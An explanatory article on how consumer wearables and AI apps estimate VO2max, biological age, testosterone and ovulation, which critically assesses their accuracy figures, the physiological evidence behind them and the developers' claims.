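# Consumer AI apps and wearables that infer hormones, fitness and ageing: accuracy, claims and regulation

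## How an app turns a photo or a pulse signal into a health claim

Many phone apps, watches, rings and wristbands now report things about the body that they do not measure directly, such as hormone levels, fitness or the rate of ageing. Their software estimates these from signals that are easy to collect, like a photo or a pulse, a process called physiological inference. For example, a man of 45 might use three of these products. A selfie app gives him a testosterone score of 62 out of 100. His watch shows a VO2max of 36, meaning that in hard exercise his body can use at most 36 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight each minute. His wristband's app estimates his biological age, or how aged his body is, at 49.

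The man and his readings are invented, but he could get each number from a real product: TestMaxxer (an iPhone app), the Apple Watch and WHOOP (a screenless wristband). The three numbers look equally reliable on a phone, so seeing how they differ requires knowing how each company produces its figure.

In February 2026, 37% of US adults had a smartwatch, according to Pew Research Center's *About 4 in 10 U.S. adults have a smartwatch* (2026). Rock Health's *What's your score*, an analysis of a 2025 survey of 8,000 adults, found that 46% had a wearable of any kind, up from 13% in 2015. In the same survey, 8% had a smart ring, according to Fierce Healthcare's *A look at wearable adoption trends and who's using 'smart' devices*. YouGov's *Technology Use* (2026) found that 33% of adult citizens were using a smartwatch or fitness tracker and another 19% had stopped. OpenAI says that more than 230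 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, as cited by the columnist Geoffrey Fowler in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026).

Medical-device law, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces in the United States, applies to products with a medical purpose and can require evidence before sale. Consumer-protection law also covers ordinary advertising, and requires a company to have evidence for an objective claim before making it.

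### What the sensors record

Most wearable pulse readings start with photoplethysmography (PPG). A small lamp shines light into the skin, and a detector beside it records how much returns. Blood absorbs light, so the extra blood that arrives with each heartbeat slightly reduces the amount that returns. *Non-Intrusive Monitoring of Vital Signs in the Lower Limbs Using Optical Sensors* divides the signal into this pulsing part and a steady part, which depends on factors such as skin thickness and the gap between sensor and skin. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Wearable Blood Pressure Monitoring in Resource-Limited Settings*, over 95% of the detected light comes from tissue that does not pulse. The pulsing part is so small that a loose strap or a swinging arm can obscure it.

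Jamieson, Chico and colleagues (2025) point out in *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* that the trace also has no units. It has the shape of a pulse wave, so an app can read the timing of the beats directly from it, but needs a model or a calibration to estimate blood pressure.

Remote PPG uses a camera to detect the pulse from a distance, through small colour changes in a video of the face, an idea Verkruysse and colleagues introduced in 2008. Later methods statistically separate the heartbeat from other causes of colour change, though *Mobile Imaging Solutions for Medical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about which patches of the face matter most. These methods all need video, so an app that analyses a single selfie can't measure the pulse and has to rely on the face's appearance.

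Accelerometers record movement along three axes, and software turns that into steps, body position and bouts of activity. A skin thermometer records the temperature of the wrist or finger, which changes with room temperature and bedding as well as the body's rhythms. Some watches can also take an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that takes about 30 seconds and requires the wearer to keep a finger on the watch.

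### From signal to advice

Most makers keep their formulas private. Apple (2021) described its VO2max estimate in some detail, though, and it makes a good worked case.

The process starts with signals from the optical pulse sensor, accelerometer, gyroscope, barometer and GPS, which software then cleans. According to *Wearables for Telemonitoring in ATTR-Amyloidosis*, wearables typically sample the pulse 21 to 64 times a second and keep only oscillations between 0.5 and 15 cycles per second, which removes the slow drift caused by breathing. They also grade the quality of each pulse. Apple also discards whole stretches of exercise, keeping only outdoor walks, runs and hikes on fairly flat ground, with a good GPS and pulse signal and enough exertion to raise the heart rate about 30% of the way from rest to maximum.

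The software then extracts features from what remains, which are the few quantities that carry the useful information. The main one here is how much the heart rate rises for a given amount of work, since a fitter person's heart beats fewer times over the same walk. The estimate can therefore be wrong when something the watch cannot detect changes the heart rate. Carrying a heavy rucksack or walking on soft sand raises it, which makes the wearer seem less fit. Drugs such as beta blockers hold it down, which makes the wearer seem fitter. For people in Apple's validation group who took such drugs, the estimates were 11.8 units too high, and 1.6 too high once the phone's settings listed the medication.

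Next, a model has to connect the features to the quantity of interest, which requires data from people in whom that quantity has been measured. Apple used 534 participants to design the algorithm and held back 221 others to check it. The usual reference standard for VO2max, the accepted measurement against which an estimate is checked, is an exercise test to exhaustion with a face mask that analyses the breath. Apple used a weaker reference, projecting each person's maximum from lighter effort with a maximum heart rate predicted from age.

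The VO2max estimate appears as a number between 14 and 60, with a ranking for age and sex. Users who opt in get an alert, with text on possible causes, if their estimate stays in the lowest fifth for their age and sex or, from the age of 60, below 18 for men and 15 for women. Other software can also interpret the estimate. When Fowler connected his Apple Watch data to ChatGPT Health and asked for a grade, it gave his heart an F. It relied heavily on the VO2max estimate even with his medical records attached, so an error that is tolerable in a fitness chart affected a judgement about his heart. His doctor disagreed with the grade.

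WHOOP's age number cannot follow the same route, because nobody has a "true" biological age to train a model on. WHOOP's *Healthspan* page describes the number as a "proxy for your physiological age". Lee, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The WHOOP Healthspan Feature*, the company's white paper, give the arithmetic. Six months of data feed nine contributors, among them sleep duration, steps, resting heart rate and VO2max. For each, the company takes a hazard ratio (HR) from published research, that is, the risk of death at the user's level relative to a comparison person. The risk of death rises by roughly 10% with each year of age, so a hazard ratio converts into years as

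*t* = 10 × ln(HR)

A habit that raises the risk by 22% adds about two years. The app corrects for overlap between contributing factors and then adds up the years.

WHOOP chose to compare users with someone who meets health recommendations, so the average American adult will probably get a WHOOP Age above his or her real one. The calculation also uses an estimate of VO2max, so errors in that estimate affect the result. Lee and colleagues cite a 13% lower risk of death for each additional 3.5 units of VO2max. At that rate, a reading 6 units too low would add about 2.4 years to a person's WHOOP Age before the overlap correction.

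TestMaxxer's process is shorter. Its App Store listing describes a two-minute questionnaire on training, diet, sleep and stress, and an optional selfie, which goes to Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. The app then gives a "T-Score" from 0 to 100 that "reflects your testosterone levels", along with diet, workout and supplement advice. The listing describes no blood-test data from a group of men to support the score, and its disclaimer calls the result an estimate and no substitute for a doctor. Whether a face can show testosterone levels is a separate question of physiology.

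### Four kinds of output

It helps to sort the numbers on a health app's screen by what could prove them wrong.

Pulse rate is close to a direct measurement because software counts beats in the light signal. Jamieson and colleagues found that the count is within about 2 beats a minute of an ECG at rest, with larger errors during exercise. A watch's VO2max figure is an estimate, which users can check against a reference standard by taking a treadmill test, at some expense.

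A composite score such as "readiness" or "stress" is a single number that a company calculates from body signals by its own formula. Seven of the eight brands that Jamieson and colleagues compare offer one, and the formulas differ. Withings uses only heart-rate variability (how much the interval between beats varies), Garmin adds sleep and activity, and Fitbit adds sleep and the skin's electrical conductance, which changes with sweat. These scores have no reference standard, so no laboratory can establish that a readiness of 71 should have been 58. Researchers can still test a score's usefulness by checking whether low scores predict illness or poor performance, but a score can pass that test even if the particular number means very little.

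The remaining kind of claim is a warning of possible disease, such as an alert for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. A doctor can confirm or dismiss the warning, so errors are either missed cases or false alarms.

WHOOP Age is a composite score expressed in years. The testosterone score is harder to classify. It is named after a hormone that blood tests measure, but its scale of 0 to 100 has no units, so it can't be compared directly with a lab result. A study could check whether men with higher scores have more testosterone, but a single user could not tell from his own blood test whether his score of 62 was right.

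### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose five people take a treadmill test and also wear a watch. These readings are invented.

| Person | VO2max, treadmill | VO2max, watch | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 38 | +8 |
| B | 35 | 33 | −2 |
| C | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| D | 45 | 37 | −8 |
| E | 50 | 51 | +1 |

Bias is the average error, with positive and negative errors offsetting each other, and here it is zero. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors regardless of sign, which here is (8 + 2 + 1 + 8 + 1) ÷ 5 = 4. The limits of agreement are the range that should contain about 95% of the errors. They are the bias plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the errors, or roughly −11 to +11 here. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect straight-line match and 0 for none. Here it is 0.70.

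A company could truthfully advertise that this watch has no average error, even though it rates A as fitter than D when D is 15 units fitter. Real data can look similar. Jamieson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of watch estimates made during outdoor running, which found a bias of −0.09 and limits of agreement of about −17 to +17. It drew mostly on small studies of young, active people.

Bias can also be large. In *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (2025), 30 people wore the watch for five to ten days and then took a maximal treadmill test. The watch read 6.07 units too low on average, with a mean absolute error of 6.92. The limits of agreement ran from 18.26 below the treadmill value to 6.11 above it, so a person with a true value of 40 might see a reading from about 22 to 46. Apple had reported that its estimates were 1.4 units too high. The less rigorous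 reference measurement may explain part of the difference between these results, and the 2025 sample was small.

Correlation is the figure to be most careful with, because two methods can correlate highly and still agree poorly. *Reference method matters* (2026) compared body fat from an optical body scan with body fat from three X-ray scanners in 99 people. The correlations were around 0.9, but the limits of agreement were about 8 to 10 percentage points either side of the average difference. The participants ranged from very lean to severely obese, and almost any sensible method would put such a varied group in roughly the right order, which raises the correlation.

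A watch that overestimates fitness by a constant amount can still measure improvement correctly. If person A trains for a year and goes from 30 to 34 on the treadmill while the watch goes from 38 to 42, both show a gain of 4. Apple's readings are steady enough to make this plausible, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 units for a typical user. But an estimate based mostly on age, sex and weight would also be steady. Better evidence comes from a study of 48 adults with congenital heart disease, cited by Jamieson and colleagues, in which changes in the watch's estimate tracked changes in the laboratory value well despite a large bias. A trend also depends on keeping the same device, and Fowler's resting heart rate reading jumped whenever he bought a new watch.

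Flags are judged by sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. One study that Jamieson and colleagues cite found that the Apple Watch 6 had 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity for atrial fibrillation. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 users had the condition, the watch would flag 17 of them, along with 245 of the 980 without it. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, would be 17 out of 262, or 6%. In a heart clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients had the condition, it would be 59%.

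An accuracy figure from a hospital does not carry over to the public, and especially not to people who buy smartwatches. In Pew Research Center's *Just under half of adults under 50 have a smartwatch* (2026), 44% of adults under 50 owned one, compared with 24% of those aged 65 and over, who are much more likely to have atrial fibrillation.

### Scores without training data

Until a few years ago, estimating a bodily quantity from a photo required collecting photos of people with known values, and researchers still do this. *Digital Scale* (2025) presents a model trained this way to estimate body mass index, with an average error of 7.9% on full-body pictures and 13.4% on a previously unseen dataset. The model was less accurate when only the face was visible.

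A developer can now build such an app without collecting training data. General image-and-language models accept any picture with any question and produce text. If the developer requests a score out of 100, the model is likely to produce one, even if it has never processed a face paired with a blood result. This can work well when the picture contains the relevant evidence. Faces show age, for example, and the internet has many captioned photos of them. *VLAgeBench* (2026) tests such models on guessing age from a face without training for the task, and earlier work that it reviews found that GPT-4o could do this, with some trouble on the very young and very old.

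An AI model can return a number even when the photo holds no evidence for it. In *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, Wang, Lane and Waki (2026) sent each of 40 meal photos to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 sixty times. Energy estimates were the most stable. Estimates of salt and fibre, which a photo hardly shows, fluctuated drastically for the same image. Their explanation is that the model falls back on general knowledge of what such meals contain. A testosterone score from a selfie could be produced in much the same way, as a plausible figure for a man with that appearance and those questionnaire answers.

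Repeating a query exposes some of a model's errors, but not all. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, a blogger's account of a preprint from April 2026, covers 26,904 queries to four models about 13 food photos. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates for one photo of paella ranged from 55 to 484 grams of carbohydrate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated about 28 grams for a cheese sandwich in 510 queries, with almost no variation, but the true figure was 40. The models also gave a confidence score for every item, but those scores barely correlated with accuracy. One explanation, from *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), is that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, and the model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right.

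An app's health claim may not depend on the picture it is given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from late 2025 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details with full confidence more than 60% of the time, and newer versions were sometimes worse than older ones. When asked for a diagnosis from a missing scan or skin photo, the models tended to report disease. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a system's answers with and without the picture; if the answers barely change, the system is not basing them on the picture. TestMaxxer would be easy to test this way, because the face scan is optional and a user who skips it still gets a T-Score.

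## Physiological reasoning: can a face show testosterone?

Several competitors of TestMaxxer, the app that scores testosterone out of 100, use different inputs. NexgenAI Solution's *CheckMyTest* asks only about daily habits but gives its answer in ng/dL (nanograms per decilitre of blood), the unit used in American lab reports. The developer of Genius Hormo promises "real-time estimates" of hormones from Apple Watch or WHOOP data. T-Boost's *Testosterone Tracker* is mainly a food scanner, but it also offers a monthly face scan for "visible hormonal markers" such as skin clarity and jawline. Body Score AI's *At-Home Testosterone Test* is an online questionnaire, and the company compares its $9.99 monthly fee with $100 to $250 for a lab test.

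| Product | Date on page | User supplies | User gets | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestMaxxer | 2025 | Questionnaire, optional selfie | Score, 0–100 | Not a medical device; not a blood test |
| CheckMyTest | 2025 | Questionnaire | Estimate in ng/dL | Not a medical device; no substitute for lab testing |
| Genius Hormo | None | Watch or wristband data | Hormone estimates | See a doctor before medical decisions |
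| T-Boost | 2026 | Food scans, habits, Apple Health data, monthly selfie | Score | Educational only; not for diagnosis |
| Body Score AI | None | Questionnaire | Score, 0–100, and a category up to "Optimal" | Does not replace medical diagnosis |

None of these developers cites a published study that checks the product against blood tests. Body Score AI comes closest to claiming one. It advertises "92-95% accuracy" against laboratory tests in some places and "92-95% correlation" in others, although accuracy and correlation are different measures. It also mentions thousands of questionnaires paired with blood results, but names no study, sample size or laboratory. MARKABLE sells a 60-second face scan for hormonal wellness. Its undated page *Facial Biomarkers and Hormonal Health* lists papers on oestrogen and skin and on recognising genetic conditions from faces, but no test of its own scan.

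The disclaimers may affect whether regulators treat these apps as medical devices, but they have no bearing on whether the numbers are right.

### The argument a face scan needs

TestMaxxer's App Store listing offers the selfie "for enhanced accuracy", on the grounds that jawline, facial structure and skin quality correlate with testosterone. For the photo to improve the estimate, four things have to be true:

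1. Testosterone shapes a man's face.
2. The adult face still follows his present level, and is not just a record of his adolescence.
3. An ordinary phone photo preserves the difference.
4. The app's model has learned to recognise it.

A photo is useless for this purpose if any one of them fails. (Genius Hormo would need a separate argument, that testosterone affects pulse and movement in some recognisable way, and its developer does not offer one.)

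### Puberty

Testosterone seems to shape the growing face. *Does the facial width-to-height ratio map onto variability in men's testosterone concentrations?* (Bird, Cid Jofré and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of boys with delayed puberty in which testosterone treatment altered the growth of the skull and face. Most later research uses the facial width-to-height ratio, which is the distance between the cheekbones divided by the distance from upper lip to brow. Psychologists had linked a high ratio to aggression in men, and testosterone looked like a possible cause of both.

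If so, the ratio should rise with testosterone during puberty. *Facial Width-To-Height Ratio (fWHR) Is Not Associated with Adolescent Testosterone Levels* (Hodges-Simeon, Hanson Sobraske and colleagues, 2016) tested this in 75 males aged 8 to 23 from the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. The researchers measured testosterone in saliva and took facial proportions from photographs. The correlation between testosterone and the ratio was 0.13, which could easily be chance. Three other facial proportions did correlate with testosterone, at strengths from 0.31 to 0.57.

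But a boy of 10 and a man of 20 differ in both testosterone and face shape because one of them has grown up. With age held constant, the correlations for the three other proportions shrank to 0.13 or less, while the correlation for the width-to-height ratio rose to 0.28.

That reversal led to a dispute. Welker, Bird and Arnocky (2016), in a commentary under the same title, argued that the age-adjusted figure was the right one. They reanalysed the data and got 0.25 for the whole sample and 0.35 for ages 12 to 16, though the second figure came from about 33 boys and was barely significant. For ages 12 to 18, which may fit Tsimane puberty better, it was 0.24 and not significant. Hodges-Simeon, Richardson and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, accepted that testosterone may well widen the face relative to its height. But they found that growing taller pushes the ratio the other way, so the two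 effects cancel, and they maintained that the ratio gives little useful information about testosterone. They also objected that people judging a rival by his face could not first correct for his age.

An app could make that correction because it asks for the user's age. But a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation, and it was measured in boys in the middle of puberty. Hodges-Simeon and colleagues note that later changes in adult testosterone have little effect on facial growth, and the apps are sold mostly to grown men.

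### Studies of grown men

*Telling facial metrics* (Lefevre, Lewis and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence for a link in adults. Lefevre and colleagues measured testosterone in 185 men before and after a speed-dating event, and once in another 92 men. Bird and colleagues give the correlation between testosterone and facial width-to-height ratio as 0.13 in the first group, just short of statistical significance, and 0.26 in the second. Lefevre and colleagues found no link between testosterone and the overall masculinity of face shape.

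Bird and colleagues then combined seven samples totalling 780 men, which gave them a 95% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13. Most of the men gave saliva, and those in one sample gave blood. The correlation was −0.04. When they added the data from Lefevre and colleagues, for a total of 1,041 men, it was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.07. Even a correlation of 0.07 would account for only about half a percent of the variation between men.

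Body fat could still be masking a real positive link, because heavier people tend to have higher facial width-to-height ratios and obesity lowers testosterone. Bird and colleagues had no weight data and acknowledged the problem. Single saliva samples are also noisy, which weakens any correlation. But Kordsmeyer, Freund and colleagues also found no link in *Further evidence that facial width-to-height ratio and global facial masculinity*. Their Göttingen study used saliva from 140 men and both saliva and hair from 151 women. Hair accumulates hormone over a longer period than a single saliva sample covers, but only the women gave hair.

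Findings for facial masculinity as a whole are more mixed than those for the ratio alone. Bird and colleagues describe a study of 38 men in which women's ratings of facial masculinity correlated 0.34 with testosterone. In another, observers judged a blend of high-testosterone men's faces more masculine than a blend of low-testosterone faces. Later work on ratings found no link, and a study of 47 men that measured masculinity from the face's geometry found a non-significant correlation of 0.19. These samples are small, and a correlation of 0.34 in 38 men is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.6. Kordsmeyer and colleagues studied more men and found no link for overall masculinity either. A model that examines the whole face might pick up something that the ratio misses, but the larger studies give little reason to expect much.

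### A moving target

A more basic problem with reading a man's current testosterone level from his face is that the level changes during the day while his jaw stays the same. According to a published commentary on the study *Association between life's essential 8 and male biochemical androgen deficiency*, testosterone peaks between 6 and 7 in the morning, is lowest between 7 and 8 in the evening, and can fall by half or more in between. *Impact and Outcomes of Pretreatment Total Serum Testosterone on Localized Prostate Cancer* gives a typical swing of about 25% either side of the day's average, so a man who averages 400 ng/dL would have about 500 at his peak and 300 at his lowest.

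Other changes in testosterone happen over hours or days. Swallowing glucose lowers it by 25%, according to *Investigating the basis of sexual dysfunction during late-onset hypogonadism*. The American Association of Clinical Endocrinology (AACE, 2026) also lists illness, poor sleep, stress and alcohol as temporary causes of a low reading. A face could therefore indicate, at best, something like a man's long-run average.

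Doctors handle this variation by controlling the conditions and repeating the test. The Endocrine Society's *Statement on Testosterone Replacement Therapy* (2026) requires symptoms plus at least two early-morning fasting tests, with a common threshold near 300 ng/dL. In *Adult Male Hypogonadism*, Anawalt, O'Connor and Grossmann (2026) put the cut-off between 264 and 300 ng/dL and the sampling time between 7 and 10 am. For men with obesity or diabetes, they also want an estimate of free testosterone, the part not bound to proteins in the blood, because total testosterone can be misleading.

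The second test matters because 30% of men with a low first result have a normal one on repeat, according to Bhasin, Brito and colleagues in the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline, *Testosterone Therapy in Men With Hypogonadism*. Results also vary between laboratories. When 1,133 laboratories measured the same sample from one man with low testosterone, their results ranged from 45 to 365 ng/dL, which includes both severe deficiency and a normal level. The society recommends an assay certified by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's standardisation programme, which has run since 2010.

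Prescribers often skip these steps. At a June 2026 meeting of the Endocrine Society, researchers reported on 200 men who had received a first testosterone prescription at the University of Michigan's health system. Only 12% had the two low morning results.

The apps promise to "optimize" testosterone, but AACE states that no one has defined an optimal level for performance. It is therefore unclear what Body Score AI's top category refers to.

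### What a photo keeps

Even if the adult face did carry a faint trace of present testosterone, distortion from the camera could easily hide it. In *Updating evidence on facial metrics*, published online in October 2025, Jones, Kordsmeyer and colleagues measured 1,949 faces using five versions of the width-to-height ratio and adjusted for height and weight. Women had slightly higher ratios than men, the opposite of what the testosterone theory predicts, but the difference was smaller than the distortion that camera settings can cause. Changing the zoom alone alters the apparent shape of a face, as Petrova (2026) explains in *A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test*.

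Those were laboratory photographs of people facing the camera with neutral expressions. Selfies vary in camera distance, head tilt and lighting. T-Boost's monthly comparison is especially vulnerable to these differences, because moving the phone can make a jawline look sharper.

Jones and colleagues also looked at facial width by itself and found that men have much wider faces than women of the same body size. The study did not measure hormones, so this finding does not show that the apps work. Testosterone also differs greatly between the sexes, so almost anything that separates men from women will correlate with it in a mixed group, even if it cannot rank one man against another.

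### What the models have learned

Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) show how a model can exploit this in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*. They trained a neural network on photographs of the retina (the back of the eye) from 3,000 people in Qatar, paired with their blood results. The network appeared to predict testosterone well, explaining 54% of the variation with a mean absolute error of 3.76 nmol/L (about 108 ng/dL).

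They then trained the network separately on each sex. It explained 4% of the variation in testosterone among men and 3% among women. The smaller samples could not explain the drop, because halving the training data at random had only reduced the original figure to 48%. The network had learned to tell men from women and used that to estimate testosterone. A simple formula containing only age and sex did better.

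A person's sex is even easier to identify from their face than from their eyes, which this study used. A developer could therefore train a selfie model on men and women together and report a high correlation with testosterone, even if the model only detected sex and couldn't distinguish high from low levels among men.

Results are better for hormone disorders that visibly change the body. AbdAlmageed, Mirzaalian and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Facial Morphologic Features in Patients With Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia*, trained a model to recognise this inherited adrenal disorder, which often raises androgens (testosterone and related hormones) from before birth. When one of the 102 patients was compared with one of the 144 controls, the model scored the patient higher about 92% of the time. The Pathologist's *Hand Photos May Flag Rare Hormone Disorder* (2026) describes a model that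 detects acromegaly, an excess of growth hormone that gradually enlarges the hands and feet.

The closest work to predicting hormone levels themselves is *Identification of Intracranial Germ Cell Tumors Based on Facial Photos*, which describes a model for identifying a type of brain tumour. The model's output correlated with several hormones, including oestradiol and prolactin, but testosterone is not among those listed. These patients have an illness that disturbs their hormones, sometimes during childhood. None of this research estimates testosterone from the faces of healthy men, and TestMaxxer's developer does not describe training Gemini for the task.

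### How a constant guess becomes "76% accurate"

An app's accuracy percentage can look impressive even if its estimates use no information about the user. Suppose men's testosterone is normally distributed with a mean of 500 ng/dL and a standard deviation of 150. These are round numbers for illustration, but they are plausible, since Bhasin and colleagues give a reference range of 264 to 916 for healthy, non-obese young men.

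Now imagine an app that ignores the selfie and every answer, and always reports 500. In a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the app's mean absolute error is

150 × √(2/π) ≈ 120 ng/dL

That is 24% of 500, and the developer could advertise the app as "76% accurate".

An app would look even more accurate if accuracy meant the share of users it classifies correctly. About 9% of these men have a level below 300, so an app that tells every user his testosterone is not low would be right about 91% of the time while missing every man whose level is low. Body Score AI does not explain how it calculated its 92–95% accuracy, so users cannot tell whether that figure reflects any ability to detect low testosterone.

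If a predictor's correlation with the true testosterone level is *r*, the best estimate based on it still has a standard error of 150 × √(1 − *r*²).

| Correlation with true level | Standard error left (ng/dL) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150 |
| 0.10 | 149 |
| 0.35 | 141 |
| 0.50 | 130 |
| 0.92 | 59 |
| 0.95 | 47 |

Bird and colleagues' results put the facial ratio's correlation with testosterone below 0.1, and even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the error by only 1 ng/dL. With a signal that weak, a properly calibrated app would give about 95% of users an estimate between 470 and 530 ng/dL. If an app instead gives one man 350 and another 700, nearly all of that difference is noise.

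The table also shows how ambitious Body Score AI's claim is. A correlation of 0.92 to 0.95 would leave an error of only about 50 to 60 ng/dL, while testosterone can swing by 200 ng/dL in a day. If accuracy means the same as in the 76% example, 92% accuracy requires a correlation of about 0.94 and 95% requires 0.98, so accuracy and correlation are not interchangeable here.

### What the questions could add

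The questionnaire has a better physiological basis than the selfie. Bhasin and colleagues list age, obesity, diabetes and sleep disorders among the things that affect testosterone. Anawalt and colleagues attribute low testosterone to obesity in 2% to 8% of men, and to disease of the testes, pituitary or hypothalamus in less than 1%. A form that asks about age, weight and sleep could reasonably predict a lower level for a heavy man of 60 with sleep apnoea than for a lean man of 25.

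How much this helps depends on a correlation that none of these developers has published. If it were 0.4, the standard error in the example would fall from 150 to 137. Bhasin and colleagues also report that genes explain a substantial part of the differences between men, and questions about sleep or diet will not capture that part.

Bhasin and colleagues consider questionnaires designed specifically to detect low testosterone too inaccurate for screening. One reason is that the symptoms are so common. In a large European study they cite, only three symptoms, all sexual, clustered with low testosterone: fewer morning erections, low desire and erectile dysfunction. TestMaxxer's listed questions cover energy, stress, sleep and training, but not sexual function. Body Score AI's questions do include it.

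Adding a selfie to the questionnaire may provide very little new information. A face shows roughly how old and how heavy someone is, but the user has already typed in his age and weight. A developer could compare the app's scores with and without the photo to see whether it changes them, but would also need properly timed blood samples from a few hundred men to see whether it makes them more accurate.

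The questionnaire also undermines the progress charts that several of these apps offer. Body Score AI recommends a weekly test to see how changes in habits affect testosterone, but it calculates the result from the habits the user reports. A man who enters eight hours of sleep instead of six will presumably get a higher score straight away, even if his testosterone has not changed. Some of the advice may still work: Anawalt and colleagues report that men with obesity who lose at least 5% of their weight typically see a significant rise in testosterone. A user would need blood tests before and after to know whether his own testosterone had risen.

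## Comparison with hormone tests: menstrual-cycle hormones from a wristband or ring

Wearables that track the menstrual cycle have a much better physiological basis than apps that score testosterone from a selfie. A cycle runs from the first day of one period to the first day of the next. In the first part, the follicular phase, follicle-stimulating hormone (FSH) helps an egg mature and oestrogen builds up the lining of the womb. A surge of luteinizing hormone (LH) then triggers ovulation, the release of the egg. In the luteal phase that follows, the ovary makes progesterone, which raises body temperature.

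Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the rise in temperature at 0.3 to 0.7 °C in *The diagnostic accuracy of wearable digital technology in detecting fertility window*, a meta-analysis of 27 studies. Resting heart rate rises by about 2.5%, and heart-rate variability falls by about the same proportion. Software can compare each night with the same woman's earlier nights, so it does not need a standard temperature for all women.

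Heart rate is a weaker signal than temperature because many other things affect it. *The menstrual cycle through the lens of a wearable device*, an analysis of WHOOP data from 2,596 women, found that resting heart rate rose 1.2% when they slept 10% less, about half the effect of the cycle itself. Shi and colleagues found that devices using temperature alone were about as accurate (87%) as those that added other signals (89%).

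### Dating ovulation from nightly temperature

*Oura Ring as a Tool for Ovulation Detection* (Thigpen, Patel and Zhang, 2025) describes the ring's algorithm for detecting ovulation. The algorithm takes finger temperatures recorded during sleep and re-centres them around zero, so that each night's value is a deviation from the average. It then discards extreme values, fills the gaps with straight lines, and filters out changes too fast or too slow to come from the menstrual cycle.

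The next step uses two thresholds instead of one, for example +0.15 and −0.15 °C (invented values). The algorithm labels nights as follicular until the temperature rises above +0.15, then as luteal until it drops below −0.15. A single threshold at zero would flip the label back and forth whenever a night was slightly cool. The algorithm estimates that ovulation occurred at the switch from follicular to luteal. Finally, it checks this estimate against the dates of the user's periods and reports no ovulation if the implied luteal phase is shorter than 7 days or longer than 17.

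This method works best in hindsight, because most of the progesterone is released after ovulation. Shilaih, Goodale and colleagues (2018), in *Modern fertility awareness methods*, found a sustained temperature rise in 82% of 437 cycles, and 86% of those rises came on the day of ovulation or later. A woman can conceive from sex up to five days before ovulation, because sperm survive that long, but only until about 24 hours after it. By the time her temperature has clearly risen, the fertile window is over or nearly over.

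Software has to rely on weaker signals or the timing of a user's previous cycles to predict the fertile window. Apple uses wrist temperature to estimate ovulation only after it has happened, and tells users not to treat its Cycle Tracking app as birth control.

### Rings and bands against ovulation tests

Thigpen and colleagues tested the Oura Ring against home urine tests for LH. Shpaichler, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of an Overnight Axillary-Temperature Sensor for Ovulation Detection*, did the same for Tempdrop, an armband that measures temperature near the armpit. Luo, Su and colleagues, in *Prediction of the fertile window and menstruation with a wearable device*, attempted the harder task of prediction with a Huawei wristband. Each study had authors from the company that makes the device.

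| Study | Device | Cycles | Main result | Company authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thigpen and colleagues | Oura Ring | 1,155 | 96.4% of ovulations detected; average error 1.26 days | 3 of 3 |
| Shpaichler and colleagues | Tempdrop | 194 | 93.3% dated to within 2 days | 2 of 5 |
| Luo and colleagues | Huawei Band 6 Pro | 354 | 70% of fertile days identified in regular cycles, 43% in irregular ones | 2 of 12 |

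Oura's 96.4% is less informative than it looks because every cycle in the study included a positive LH test. A program that reported ovulation in every cycle would have scored 100%. Thigpen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate a false-alarm rate without cycles that lacked ovulation.

The error in days is better evidence. A calendar estimate, based on the woman's usual cycle length, was wrong by 3.44 days on average, compared with 1.26 for the ring. Among women whose cycle length typically varied by more than a week, the average errors were 6.63 days for the calendar and 1.48 for the ring. The ring does seem to detect something about the current cycle that can't be worked out from a calendar.

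The reference standard was weak, though. Women reported their own test results, and some may have stopped testing after the first positive, which would put the reference date too early. An LH surge also shows only that the body is preparing to ovulate, so an ultrasound scan of the ovary is a stronger reference.

The Tempdrop result applies to a narrower group. Only 125 of the 258 women recruited provided usable cycles, which had to last 24 to 35 days and have temperatures for at least 80% of days. The algorithm also ran only after each cycle had ended. Shpaichler and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96.8% for fertile days, but their calculation allows a two-day margin at either end of the fertile window.

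The Huawei study shows how much an algorithm's apparent accuracy depends on the measure used. The algorithm identified 70% of fertile days in regular cycles but only 43% in irregular ones, while its overall accuracy fell only from 85% to 80%. The published figures imply that only about 17% of days in the irregular cycles were fertile, so a program that labelled every day infertile would have been about 83% accurate, which is better than the algorithm, without identifying any fertile days.

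Apple's watch appears to be nearly as accurate as Oura's ring at estimating the date of ovulation after it has happened. Wareable, a news site about wearables, reports an average error for the watch of 1.53 days in typical cycles and 1.91 in atypical ones, compared with 1.18 and 1.70 for Oura. The figures come from separate studies of different women, so the ranking could easily change in a direct comparison.

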